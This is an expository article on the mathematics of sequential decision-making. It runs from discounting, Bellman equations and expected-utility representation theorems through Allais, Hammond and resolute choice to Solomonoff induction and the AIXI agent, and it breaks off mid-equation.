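# Rational sequential choice by agents that act on their environment, and its relation to AIXI

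## Agents, environments and policies: the basic model

Sequential decision theory is the study of choice by an agent that acts repeatedly and whose actions can affect what happens later. It draws on probability theory, on the theory of rational preference in economics and philosophy, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from rewards. One of its best-known idealised agents is AIXI, which follows the policy that does best on a weighted average over a vast class of computable worlds. The axiomatic side of the field starts from the question of what must be true of an agent whose choices over time are consistent with one another, in a world those choices change. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if such an agent judges every possible contract (a list of payoffs, one for each outcome), then it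 acts as if it assigned probabilities to what the world will do.

### The cycle of action and percept

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment then produces a percept eₜ, which usually consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. Sunehag and Hutter also call a policy an action tree, which branches wherever the environment could produce different percepts and has exactly one action at each branching point.

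An environment is a rule that gives percepts for every history and action. It is passive if the agent's actions do not affect it, as when someone places small bets on a horse race, and reactive if they do. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the example of a diner who orders pizza or pasta every evening, likes pizza better, and dislikes eating the same dish two evenings in a row. Tonight's order changes how much the diner would enjoy pizza tomorrow, so the diner cannot judge one evening by itself.

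In a stochastic environment the rule gives probabilities. Write ν(e | h, a) for the probability that environment ν produces percept e after history h and action a. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole run of percepts:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁, a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The double bar marks the actions as inputs. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, and that it assigns no probabilities to the agent's actions. The policy supplies those, so it takes both a policy and an environment to determine the probability of each history.

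The definition allows a percept to depend on everything that has happened since the start. Practical reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation and the current action determine the probabilities of the next percept. Without that assumption, only the complete history is sure to describe the agent's situation fully, and Hutter (2003) notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that each such situation occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime. The definition still imposes one restriction, that agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts, and Leike therefore calls the model dualistic. The separation is accurate for a program playing chess but not for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

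### Value and discounting

The agent's aim is a large total reward, but over an endless future the total may be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards smaller weights whose sum is finite. With geometric discounting the weight shrinks by a constant factor γ, between 0 and 1, at each step. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is then the expected discounted reward from that point on:

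V(π, ν | h) = E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ]

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) multiply this sum by 1 − γ, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give values between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the ranking of policies. The factor γ also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. At γ = 0.9, the next 44 rewards carry about 99 per cent of the total weight.

Many other discount functions can lead an agent to abandon its earlier plans. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but reverse that preference 30 days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. An agent is time consistent if it later carries out the plan it earlier judged best, unless it learns something the plan did not provide for. Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different list of weights at every age, and prove that it is time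 consistent in all environments if and only if each later list is proportional to the original one over the times still to come. If the weights depend only on how long the agent has to wait, the ratio between the weights for one delay and the next must then be constant, so only geometric discounting is time consistent. The economist Robert Strotz had obtained that special case in 1955.

Another of their examples shows how bad the alternative can be. An agent can collect a single reward now or wait for it to grow from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. Suppose the agent counts the current reward and the next one equally and ignores everything later. The next reward is always larger, so at every step the agent waits, intending to collect at the following step, and it never receives anything. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 compares 0.5, 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, 0.81 × 3/4 ≈ 0.608 and 0.729 × 4/5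 ≈ 0.583, waits twice, and collects 3/4 as it had planned.

Geometric value has a convenient recursive form, the Bellman equation. The reward stream splits into the next reward and everything after it, so for a policy whose action at h is a,

V(π, ν | h) = Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [ r + γ V(π, ν | hae) ]

where r is the reward in percept e and hae is the history extended by one step. Replacing the policy's action by the best available one gives an equation for the optimal value V*:

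V*(ν | h) = maxₐ Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [ r + γ V*(ν | hae) ]

Some policy always attains this maximum if there are finitely many actions and percepts and the rewards are bounded, conditions that Leike assumes throughout.

### One plan or many decisions: a worked example

A farmer with a sack of grain is planning for two seasons. In the first season, the farmer can eat the grain, for a reward of 0.3, or sow it, for a reward of 0. Then it rains, with probability 0.7, or there is a drought. The farmer sees the weather and then either harvests or goes fishing. Fishing always gives a reward of 0.4. Harvesting a sown field gives 1 after rain and 0.2 after drought, and harvesting a bare field gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The environment is reactive because the farmer's first action affects what a harvest will be worth, even though it has no influence on the weather.

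One way to solve the problem is to choose a whole policy at the start. A policy needs a first action and a response to each kind of weather, which makes eight candidates (leaving aside instructions for histories that the first action rules out). Their values are:

| Response to rain / to drought | Eat first | Sow first |
|---|---|---|
| harvest / harvest | 0.300 | 0.684 |
| harvest / fish | 0.408 | **0.738** |
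| fish / harvest | 0.552 | 0.306 |
| fish / fish | 0.660 | 0.360 |

The best policy is to sow, then harvest if it rains and fish if it does not.

The other way is to work backwards. In the second season, a farmer who has sown should harvest after rain (1 against 0.4) and fish after drought (0.4 against 0.2), and a farmer who has eaten the grain should fish. By the Bellman equation, sowing is then worth 0 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.738, and eating is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66. The farmer should therefore sow, which gives the same policy and value as before. A farmer who looked only at the next reward would eat the grain. Hutter makes the same point with chess, where the reward arrives only at the end of a game and an agent that maximised its next reward would play very badly.

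This agreement does not depend on the particular numbers. At the moment of sowing, the value of a policy is a sum over the kinds of weather, where each term is the probability of that weather multiplied by the value of what the policy does next. Changing the response to rain alters only the rain term. A policy that is best overall must therefore contain the best response to every kind of weather that can occur, and the same argument applies to any number of steps. Hutter states the equivalence as a theorem for a known stochastic environment. Backward calculation takes much less computation than comparing whole plans. With two actions and two possible percepts per step, there are 2³¹ (about two billion) different plans for five steps, but only 341 histories at which to pick a best action.

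Decision theorists say a problem is in normal form when the agent chooses a whole plan at once, and in extensive form when it chooses step by step. In *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) study when the two forms lead to the same choices under general choice rules, and stress that the choices can differ if the agent does not maximise expected utility. Suppose the farmer has sown and now scores each plan by its average second-season reward minus six times the variance of that reward. Harvesting after rain and fishing after drought has mean 0.82 and variance 0.0756, so it scores about 0.37. Fishing in all weathers has mean 0.4 and no variance, so it scores 0.4, and the farmer plans to fish whatever happens. If it then rains, the farmer can get a certain 1 by harvesting or a certain 0.4 by fishing, and so harvests. The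 farmer departs from the plan despite using the same rule throughout and learning nothing that the plan had not foreseen.

For an agent that maximises expected value, the equivalence lets Sunehag and Hutter treat a whole sequence of decisions as a single choice of an action tree, so that axioms about single choices also apply to sequential ones.

### Mixtures of environments

So far the farmer has known the chance of rain. An agent that does not know its environment can hold a list of candidates and give each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), with weights that sum to 1. The mixture ξ is the environment

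ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

where the sum runs over the candidates. Suppose the farmer thinks the climate is either wet, with rain in 90 per cent of seasons, or dry, with rain in 10 per cent, and gives these weights 0.75 and 0.25. The chance of rain in the coming season is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the farmer faces exactly the problem above. Hutter allows for both readings of such a number: the world may really be random, or the agent may be unsure which world it is in.

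The weights apply to whole sequences of percepts, which makes learning possible. The mixture's predictions depend on the history even though seasons are independent within each climate. In the mixture, two rainy seasons in a row have probability 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.61, compared with 0.49 if each season were an independent draw at 0.7. After one rainy season, the probability of another is therefore 0.61/0.7, or about 0.87. After a drought, the probability of rain drops to 0.3.

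Conditioning on a history h accounts for the change. It multiplies the weight of each candidate by the probability which that candidate gave to the percepts in h, and divides by the mixture's own probability for them:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Rain raises the weight of the wet climate from 0.75 to about 0.96, and drought lowers it to 0.25. The policy's probabilities don't appear in the formula because they cancel from the numerator and denominator. In this model, the probabilities of percepts can depend on the agent's actions, but choosing an action gives the agent no evidence about which environment it is in. If a candidate environment is deterministic, a single percept that contradicts it reduces its weight to zero.

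The value of a policy in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the components:

V(π, ξ | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν | h)

Leike's proof uses the fact that, for a fixed policy, the mixture's distribution over histories is the weighted sum of the components' distributions. Expectations are linear in the distribution, so the policy's value in the mixture is the same weighted sum of its values in the components. The farmer's best policy is worth 0.846 in the wet climate and 0.414 in the dry one, so its value in the mixture is 0.75 × 0.846 + 0.25 × 0.414 = 0.738. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) uses this property to replace a weighted class of environments with a single one. An agent that averages over many possible environments behaves the same as an agent that is certain of one suitably random environment.

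Optimal values do not average in this way. A farmer who knew the climate was dry would eat the grain and fish, for a value of 0.66, so a farmer told the climate in advance could expect 0.75 × 0.846 + 0.25 × 0.66 ≈ 0.80. The uninformed farmer can expect only 0.738, about 0.06 less, because one policy has to serve in both climates.

Conditioning also gives an agent no reason to revise an optimal plan, provided its discounting is time consistent. Leike observes that maximising value under the updated weights then leads to the same actions as following the plan that was best under the original weights. The original plan already included a response to each history the agent might observe.

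### Preferences and representation theorems

The reasoning so far takes the probabilities as given and derives what to do. The axiomatic approach works in the opposite direction, starting from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls preference "a comparative attitude". It is a relation that holds between two options when the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second. In a sequential problem, the options are policies. The relation is complete if the agent ranks every pair of options, and transitive if an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.

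A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms are those of an agent maximising some expected value. The probabilities, the utilities or both are derived from the preferences, depending on the theorem. Sunehag and Hutter take the rewards as given and derive the probabilities.

The farmer example shows how choices can carry that information. Let x be the reward for eating the grain and p the unknown probability of rain. Eating and then fishing is worth x + 0.36, and sowing with the best responses is worth 0.36 + 0.54p. If the farmer is indifferent between them at x = 0.378, he is choosing as if the probability of rain were 0.7. Suppose he would also sell a ticket that pays 1 immediately if it rains for 0.5, and would pay at most 0.5 to buy it. He is then choosing as if the probability were 0.5. Each choice looks reasonable alone, but no single value of p fits both.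 The axioms of a representation theorem have to exclude such combinations across all the choices an agent could face, so these theorems require preferences over a great many options, most of which the agent will never be offered.

The resulting probabilities are implicit. Sunehag and Hutter say that the decision maker could be a person, a dog, a computer or just a set of rules, and that it may reach its decisions by a method that does not mention probability. Philosophers disagree about how much such a theorem can establish. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems can neither explain what degrees of belief are nor justify requiring rational agents to have probabilistic degrees of belief and maximise expected utility.

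## From fair bets to expected utility, 1926 to 1988

### Reading beliefs off bets

Representation theorems grew out of a proposal for measuring belief. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey made it in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926 and published in 1931, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave his own version in 1937. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a proposition A is true and nothing otherwise. De Finetti took a person's degree of belief in A to be the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so someone whose price is 0.6 believes A to degree 0.6.

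Such prices must be consistent, or a bookmaker can guarantee that the bettor loses money. A bettor who pays 0.6 for a ticket on A and 0.6 for a ticket on not-A spends 1.2 and gets back 1, because exactly one of the tickets will pay. If both prices were 0.3, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from the bettor for 0.6 and collect 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and here the bettor avoids one only if the two prices sum to 1. The same method works for other combinations of bets. If a bettor's prices are 0.3 for the first horse to win, 0.2 for the second, and 0.4 for "one of these two wins", the bookmaker sells the bettor the two single tickets for 0.5 and buys the joint ticket for 0.4. The payouts cancel whichever horse wins, so the bettor loses 0.1.

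The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe of this kind for each axiom of probability: no probability is negative, a tautology has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their probabilities. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. De Finetti called such prices coherent.

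It is less clear why a possible sure loss should trouble anyone. A person can refuse to bet, and as the philosopher Alan Hájek points out, a bookmaker who took the opposite side of each bet would give the incoherent bettor a sure gain. Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this reading, the bettor's mistake is to give one thing two values, pricing a pair of tickets at 1.2 when it is certain to pay 1.

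That diagnosis assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts, which is doubtful when the stakes are money, because a second thousand pounds usually matters less to a person than the first. Ramsey therefore preferred to work with the values of outcomes. If someone is indifferent between an outcome worth 4 and a gamble that yields an outcome worth 10 if A is true and 0 if it is false, their degree of belief in A is 4/10. This method requires a scale of value that gives these numbers meaning.

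### Utilities from known probabilities

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms for such a scale in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They took the probabilities as given and derived the utilities. The options are lotteries, and tA + (1 − t)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability t and C otherwise. Sunehag and Hutter list four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, and the other two concern mixtures:

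- **Independence:** if A is preferable to B, then tA + (1 − t)C is at least as good as tB + (1 − t)C.
- **Continuity:** if A is preferable to B and B to C, then for some t the agent finds B and tA + (1 − t)C equally good.

Continuity makes utility measurable by guaranteeing that the agent finds some chance of $5 million exactly as good as a certain $1 million. If that chance is 0.8, and $5 million has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, then $1 million has utility 0.8. Independence, in a version that also covers equally good options, then allows the agent to replace $1 million with that gamble in any lottery. A 50 per cent chance of $1 million must therefore be as good as a 40 per cent chance of $5 million, and so better than a 35 per cent chance of $5 million. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best prize, and that chance is its expected utility.

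*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) states the theorem that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value represents them. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

### Savage: probabilities and utilities together

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, without assuming either. His model has states of the world, one of which is true, and consequences, which are what the agent cares about. An act assigns a consequence to each state. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy seven postulates, then there is a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence such that the agent prefers acts with higher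 expected utility.

Savage motivated several postulates with what he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he concludes that he should buy now. Under the formal postulate closest to this example, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them must depend only on their consequences within that event.

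The probabilities come from the agent's choices about where to place a prize. If an agent would rather receive $100 if it rains than $100 if it snows, it considers rain more probable. Savage's postulates also guarantee that the agent can divide the states into as many small events as necessary. Suppose it divides them into ten equally probable events, and considers rain more probable than six of them combined but less probable than seven. Then it gives rain a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and finer divisions narrow the range.

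These probabilities need only be finitely additive, meaning that the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's postulates do not imply countable additivity, which extends this rule to infinite lists of disjoint events. His agent could therefore be certain that a lamp will light up on some future day, yet give probability 0 to each particular day. For any finite set of days, the agent would be certain that the lamp will stay dark on all of them. As Sunehag and Hutter note, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1970 that a further assumption, monotone continuity, rules out such beliefs.

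### Actions that change the state

Savage and de Finetti both model an agent choosing in a passive environment. In Savage's model, an act determines the consequence in each state but does not affect which state is true. Likewise, the ticket held by de Finetti's bettor does not affect the race.

Reasoning state by state can lead to a bad choice when this condition fails. Suppose a healthy crop is worth 1 to a farmer, a blighted crop is worth 0.2, and spraying costs 0.1. If the states are "blight" and "no blight", spraying is worse by 0.1 in both, so the sure-thing principle seems to rule it out. But if spraying cuts the probability of blight from 0.5 to 0.1, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while the expected value of not spraying is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

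The usual remedy is to redefine the states so that each one specifies what would happen under every action. Here the states might be "blight whatever the farmer does", "blight only without spraying" and "no blight in either case", with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Spraying now gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and not spraying gives 0.2, 0.2 and 1. The expected values are still 0.82 and 0.6, but neither action is better in every state, so the faulty argument no longer applies.

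The remedy extends to any number of steps if we take each state to be a complete deterministic environment, which fixes the percept that would follow every history and action. A policy and such an environment together produce exactly one history, with a definite total reward. A policy is therefore a function from states to consequences, or an act in Savage's sense. This is again the normal form. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, traces the practice of reducing problems to normal form back to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

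Treating a policy as one act requires several assumptions. The agent's choice must not influence which deterministic environment is the true one. If the choice is still evidence about which one is true, causal and evidential decision theories disagree about what to do. Savage's postulates also require preferences over all functions from states to consequences, and most of these correspond to no policy. One such act pays 1 in exactly the state "blight only without spraying". Nobody could settle this bet, because the farmer sees either the result of spraying or the result of not spraying, never both. Choices between the available actions also do not determine the probability of that state. If what happens with spraying were statistically independent of what happens without it, the state would have probability 0.45 instead of 0.4, but the two actions would still be worth 0.82 and 0.6.

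Finally, the reduction assumes that the agent will carry out the policy it chooses. Hammond objects that real decision problems offer chances to change one's mind, which a single choice of plan leaves out. This makes no difference for agents that maximise expected value, so the importance of the objection depends largely on whether rational agents have to satisfy the axioms.

### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

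The main evidence that people do not satisfy them comes from two sets of choices. The French economist Maurice Allais published his in 1953. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, gives them in dollars:

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
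| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Within each pair the last column is the same for both gambles, and without that column the two pairs are identical. No utility function u fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.11 u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

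Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example concerns probabilities that the agent does not know. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. To win $100, many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that they consider red more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow adds the same probability to both bets. Later theories, such as max-min choice with many priors, allow for these choices by giving up the single probability distribution.

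The standard reply is that the axioms describe how a rational agent should choose, even if people choose differently. Sunehag and Hutter agree, and consider Savage's theory inadequate as a description of human behaviour but better suited as a norm or a design principle for artificial agents.

Some philosophers reject the norm too. Buchak argues that an agent can rationally maximise risk-weighted expected utility. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the probability, and $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Gambles 1 to 4 are then worth 1, 0.9901, 0.0121 and 0.02, so the agent makes the choices that Allais described. The agent's ranking is complete and transitive, so a defender of independence needs some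 further argument to call the agent irrational. The best-known one comes from sequential choice.

### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond gave that argument in 1988, in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. He begins with a rule that specifies at least one acceptable option at every decision point of a tree, and imposes three conditions. The rule must cover every finite decision tree. It must be consistent in subtrees, which means that the acceptable options at a decision point stay the same if everything before that point is cut away. And it must be consequentialist, which means that if two trees offer the same lotteries over consequences, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same lotteries in both.

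Independence follows from comparing three trees. In the first, the agent chooses between the lotteries pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. In the second, a chance event comes first, giving the agent C with probability 1 − p and a choice between A and B with probability p. In the third, the agent chooses between A and B. The first two trees offer the same two lotteries, so by consequentialism the agent must end up with the same one in both. The third tree is a subtree of the second, so by consistency the agent must make the same choice between A and B in both. The agent therefore chooses A over B if and only if it chooses pA + (1 − p)C over pB + (1 − p)C.

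A similar argument, using trees that offer options in stages, shows that the choices fit a complete and transitive ranking. Conversely, Hammond notes that any such ranking that satisfies independence also satisfies his three conditions. These conditions do not quite yield expected utility, because an agent could satisfy them while ranking lotteries over three outcomes by the probability of the best outcome, using the probability of the second best only to break ties. Hammond excludes this with a continuity condition on behaviour as probabilities vary.

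Hammond's theorem gives less support for complete preferences than it seems to. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that it shows only that behaviour can be represented by complete preferences, in a comment on Grilo (2026), *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a plain-language summary of Hammond's paper. The rule must always name at least one acceptable option. If it names two, the theorem counts them as equally good, although an agent who found them incomparable and picked one arbitrarily would behave identically. The theorem also does not handle branches of probability zero well. Hammond's 1992 account prunes them from the tree, and he says in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that his earlier work could not treat them satisfactorily.

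The Allais choices show what the conditions exclude. Suppose A is a certain $1 million, B is a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and the agent has an 11 per cent chance of getting to choose between them. If the agent receives $1 million in the other 89 per cent of cases, planning to take A or B amounts to choosing gamble 1 or 2, and the agent plans to take A. If the agent receives nothing in those cases, it amounts to choosing gamble 3 or 4, and the agent plans to take B. But once the agent gets to choose, the options are the same under both arrangements. An agent who ignores the past must therefore choose the same option under both, and so abandons one of the two plans.

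Gustafsson, building on an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, describes a tree in which such preferences cost money. A coin toss decides whether the agent will choose between gambles 1 and 2 or between gambles 3 and 4. Suppose gambles 1 and 4 each carry a fee of $1,000, and the agent still prefers 1 to 2 and 4 to 3. The agent then pays the fee however the coin lands. Before the toss, it has a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, a 5 per cent chance of $5 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, less $1,000 in every case. Choosing gambles 2 and 3 would have given the same chances without the fee.

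### Resolute choice

These arguments assume that the agent considers only what lies ahead at each decision. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen denied that rationality requires this. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and then follows it, even when it would choose differently if it decided afresh. In the chapter *Connections*, McClennen describes resolute choice as a pragmatically defensible solution to the problem of dynamic consistency for agents who do not maximise expected utility.

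McClennen contrasts this agent with two others. Suppose someone prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3, but would choose the certain $1 million over the 10/11 chance of $5 million if offered only those two. A myopic chooser plans to take the chance but switches to the certain million when the decision comes, and has in effect played gamble 3. A sophisticated chooser foresees the switch and might pay $1,000 at the start to be bound to the original plan. A resolute chooser takes the chance as planned and pays nothing. In Gustafsson's tree, a resolute agent would likewise settle on gambles 2 and 3 before the coin toss and avoid paying the fee.

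In Hammond's terms, the resolute agent violates consistency in subtrees, because its choice between A and B depends on what the other branch would have brought. Hammond considers this condition almost tautological, because once the agent reaches a decision point, only the subtree remains and an earlier recommendation has no force. He allows one exception. If a past resolution really matters, whether the agent honours it should count among the consequences. But then $1 million received by breaking a resolution is a different consequence from $1 million received without one, and the trees in his proof no longer offer the same consequences. Hammond accepts that a sufficiently broad notion of consequence makes consequentialism a tautology, and wants the debate to be about which consequences matter. An agent whose rewards are fixed in advance cannot redescribe its outcomes in this way.

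Resoluteness makes such an agent, once it reaches the choice, pass up a certain million because of an 89 per cent risk that it already knows it has escaped. Treating a policy as one act assumes that every agent whose preferences violate independence behaves this way, though an agent that maximises expected utility does not need to be resolute.

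## Solomonoff induction and the AIXI agent, 1964 to 2005

Savage's postulates require an agent to have probabilities but leave it almost free to choose them. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a specific choice for an agent that only predicts. His method assigns higher probabilities to sequences that shorter computer programs can generate. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined this proposal with sequential decision theory to create AIXI.

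### Random programs

In the passive problem, bits arrive one at a time and the predictor has to give a probability for the next one. Solomonoff's prior, in the form that Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, uses a monotone Turing machine. This is an idealised computer that reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time, and can never go back over either. A monotone machine U is universal if it can imitate every other one: for each machine T there is a code ⟨T⟩ such that U, after reading ⟨T⟩, treats all further input as T would. Now toss a fair coin for each bit of U's input. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the probability that U's output begins with x:

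M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over the minimal programs for x, which are the inputs p that U has read exactly to the end when it writes the last bit of x. The coin produces a given p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the length of p.

Suppose a 50-bit program prints zeros forever. A string of 1,000 zeros then has a prior probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰, whereas 1,000 flips of a fair coin would produce it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A string without a pattern has no such short program. The length of the shortest program that computes an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives M(x) ≈ 2^(−K(x)) as a rule of thumb for the prior probability of a string x.

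M is a semimeasure and not an ordinary probability distribution, because some programs stop producing output. For example, a machine might read one random bit, then write zeros forever if the bit is 0, or a single 1 and nothing more if it is 1. The string "1" then has probability 1/2, but "10" and "11" have probability 0, so half of the probability is lost. U simulates this machine along with all the others, so M loses probability too. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one interpretation of the lost probability is the chance that the agent dies.

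### Dominance and the error bound

Let P_T(x) be the probability that machine T's output begins with x on random input. The coin spells out the code ⟨T⟩ with probability 2^(−ℓ(⟨T⟩)), and the bits that follow are still random, so U then behaves exactly like T on random input. Therefore

M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(⟨T⟩)) · P_T(x)

for every string x. This is dominance: M gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that T gives it, and the fraction does not shrink as the string grows.

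Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the functions P_T are exactly the lower-semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure ν is lower semicomputable if some program can produce rising estimates that converge to ν(x). For P_T(x), the program runs T on more and more inputs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever it finds another minimal program p for x. The estimate never falls, but there is no general way to know how much further it will rise, because T may still produce output on an input after a million steps without any.

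M can also be written as a mixture of these semimeasures:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

The sum runs over all lower-semicomputable semimeasures ν, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Dominance follows because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, note that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor. No program can list all the computable distributions that lose no probability, so the class has to include semimeasures that do lose some. A program can list all the monotone machines, including those that stop producing output, and the mixture of the semimeasures they generate is itself lower semicomputable.

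Dominance limits the predictor's total error. Suppose the true sequence is computable and has complexity k. The source that produces it with certainty gives each of its initial segments probability 1, so ξ gives each of them at least 2^(−k). The probability ξ gives a segment is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to its successive bits, so the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities add up to at most k ln 2. If the predictor gave the actual bit probability p, its error at that step was 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p. The errors over the whole infinite sequence therefore add up to at most k ln 2. For M the limit is k ln 2 plus a constant. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states the limit in this form. For a sequence of complexity 100, the total error is at most about 69 plus the constant. The errors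 must eventually shrink towards zero because their total is finite.

Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sources. If a program of length k computes the true probabilities, the expected sum of the squared differences between them and M's predictions is at most (k ln 2)/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, this bound is about 35 for k = 100, so M's predictions will be off by more than 0.1 at fewer than 3,500 steps on average, out of infinitely many.

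A coin whose bias is an incomputable number lies outside the class, so this bound does not cover it. Troiani and Murfet prove a bound for many such cases by constructing a single machine that draws a parameter at random, with increasing precision, and samples data from the resulting distribution. Because M dominates this machine, M's logarithmic loss on n tosses exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most about ½ ln n plus a constant. For a million tosses, ½ ln n is about 7.

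All these bounds depend on the choice of U. One universal machine can run another's programs if given a translator of some fixed length c, so changing the machine raises complexities by at most c bits. But c can be any size, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. The predictor converges because of dominance, and any positive weights give dominance. The weights do determine how much error the predictor may make on each source before it converges, but no set of weights can make that limit low for every source.

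### From sequences to environments

An agent could write its actions and percepts into one sequence and apply M to it. M would then have to predict the actions as well, and the error bound would depend on how complex they were. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a predictor that receives an input, predicts a label and then receives the correct label, which is always 0. They show that for some series of inputs, M's total error on the labels is infinite, even though the individual errors tend to zero. If the actions are the inputs and the percepts are the labels, M's total error on the percepts can be infinite even in an environment that always gives the same percept. The total stays finite if the predictor only conditions on the inputs and assigns them no probability.

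AIXI treats actions in this second way. In 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, put environments in the place of sequences. A computable environment is a chronological Turing machine, which reads action a₁, writes percept e₁, then reads a₂, and so on, so that no percept can depend on a later action. The universal mixture keeps its form:

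ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The sum now runs over all lower-semicomputable chronological semimeasures, which may lose probability at any step. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. The current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), describes it as combining sequential decision theory, Bayesian inference and algorithmic information theory. Kim and Lee use the name more broadly, for the optimal policy in a mixture over any countable class with positive weights.

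### The AIXI equation

Written out for deterministic programs, the action at step k is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

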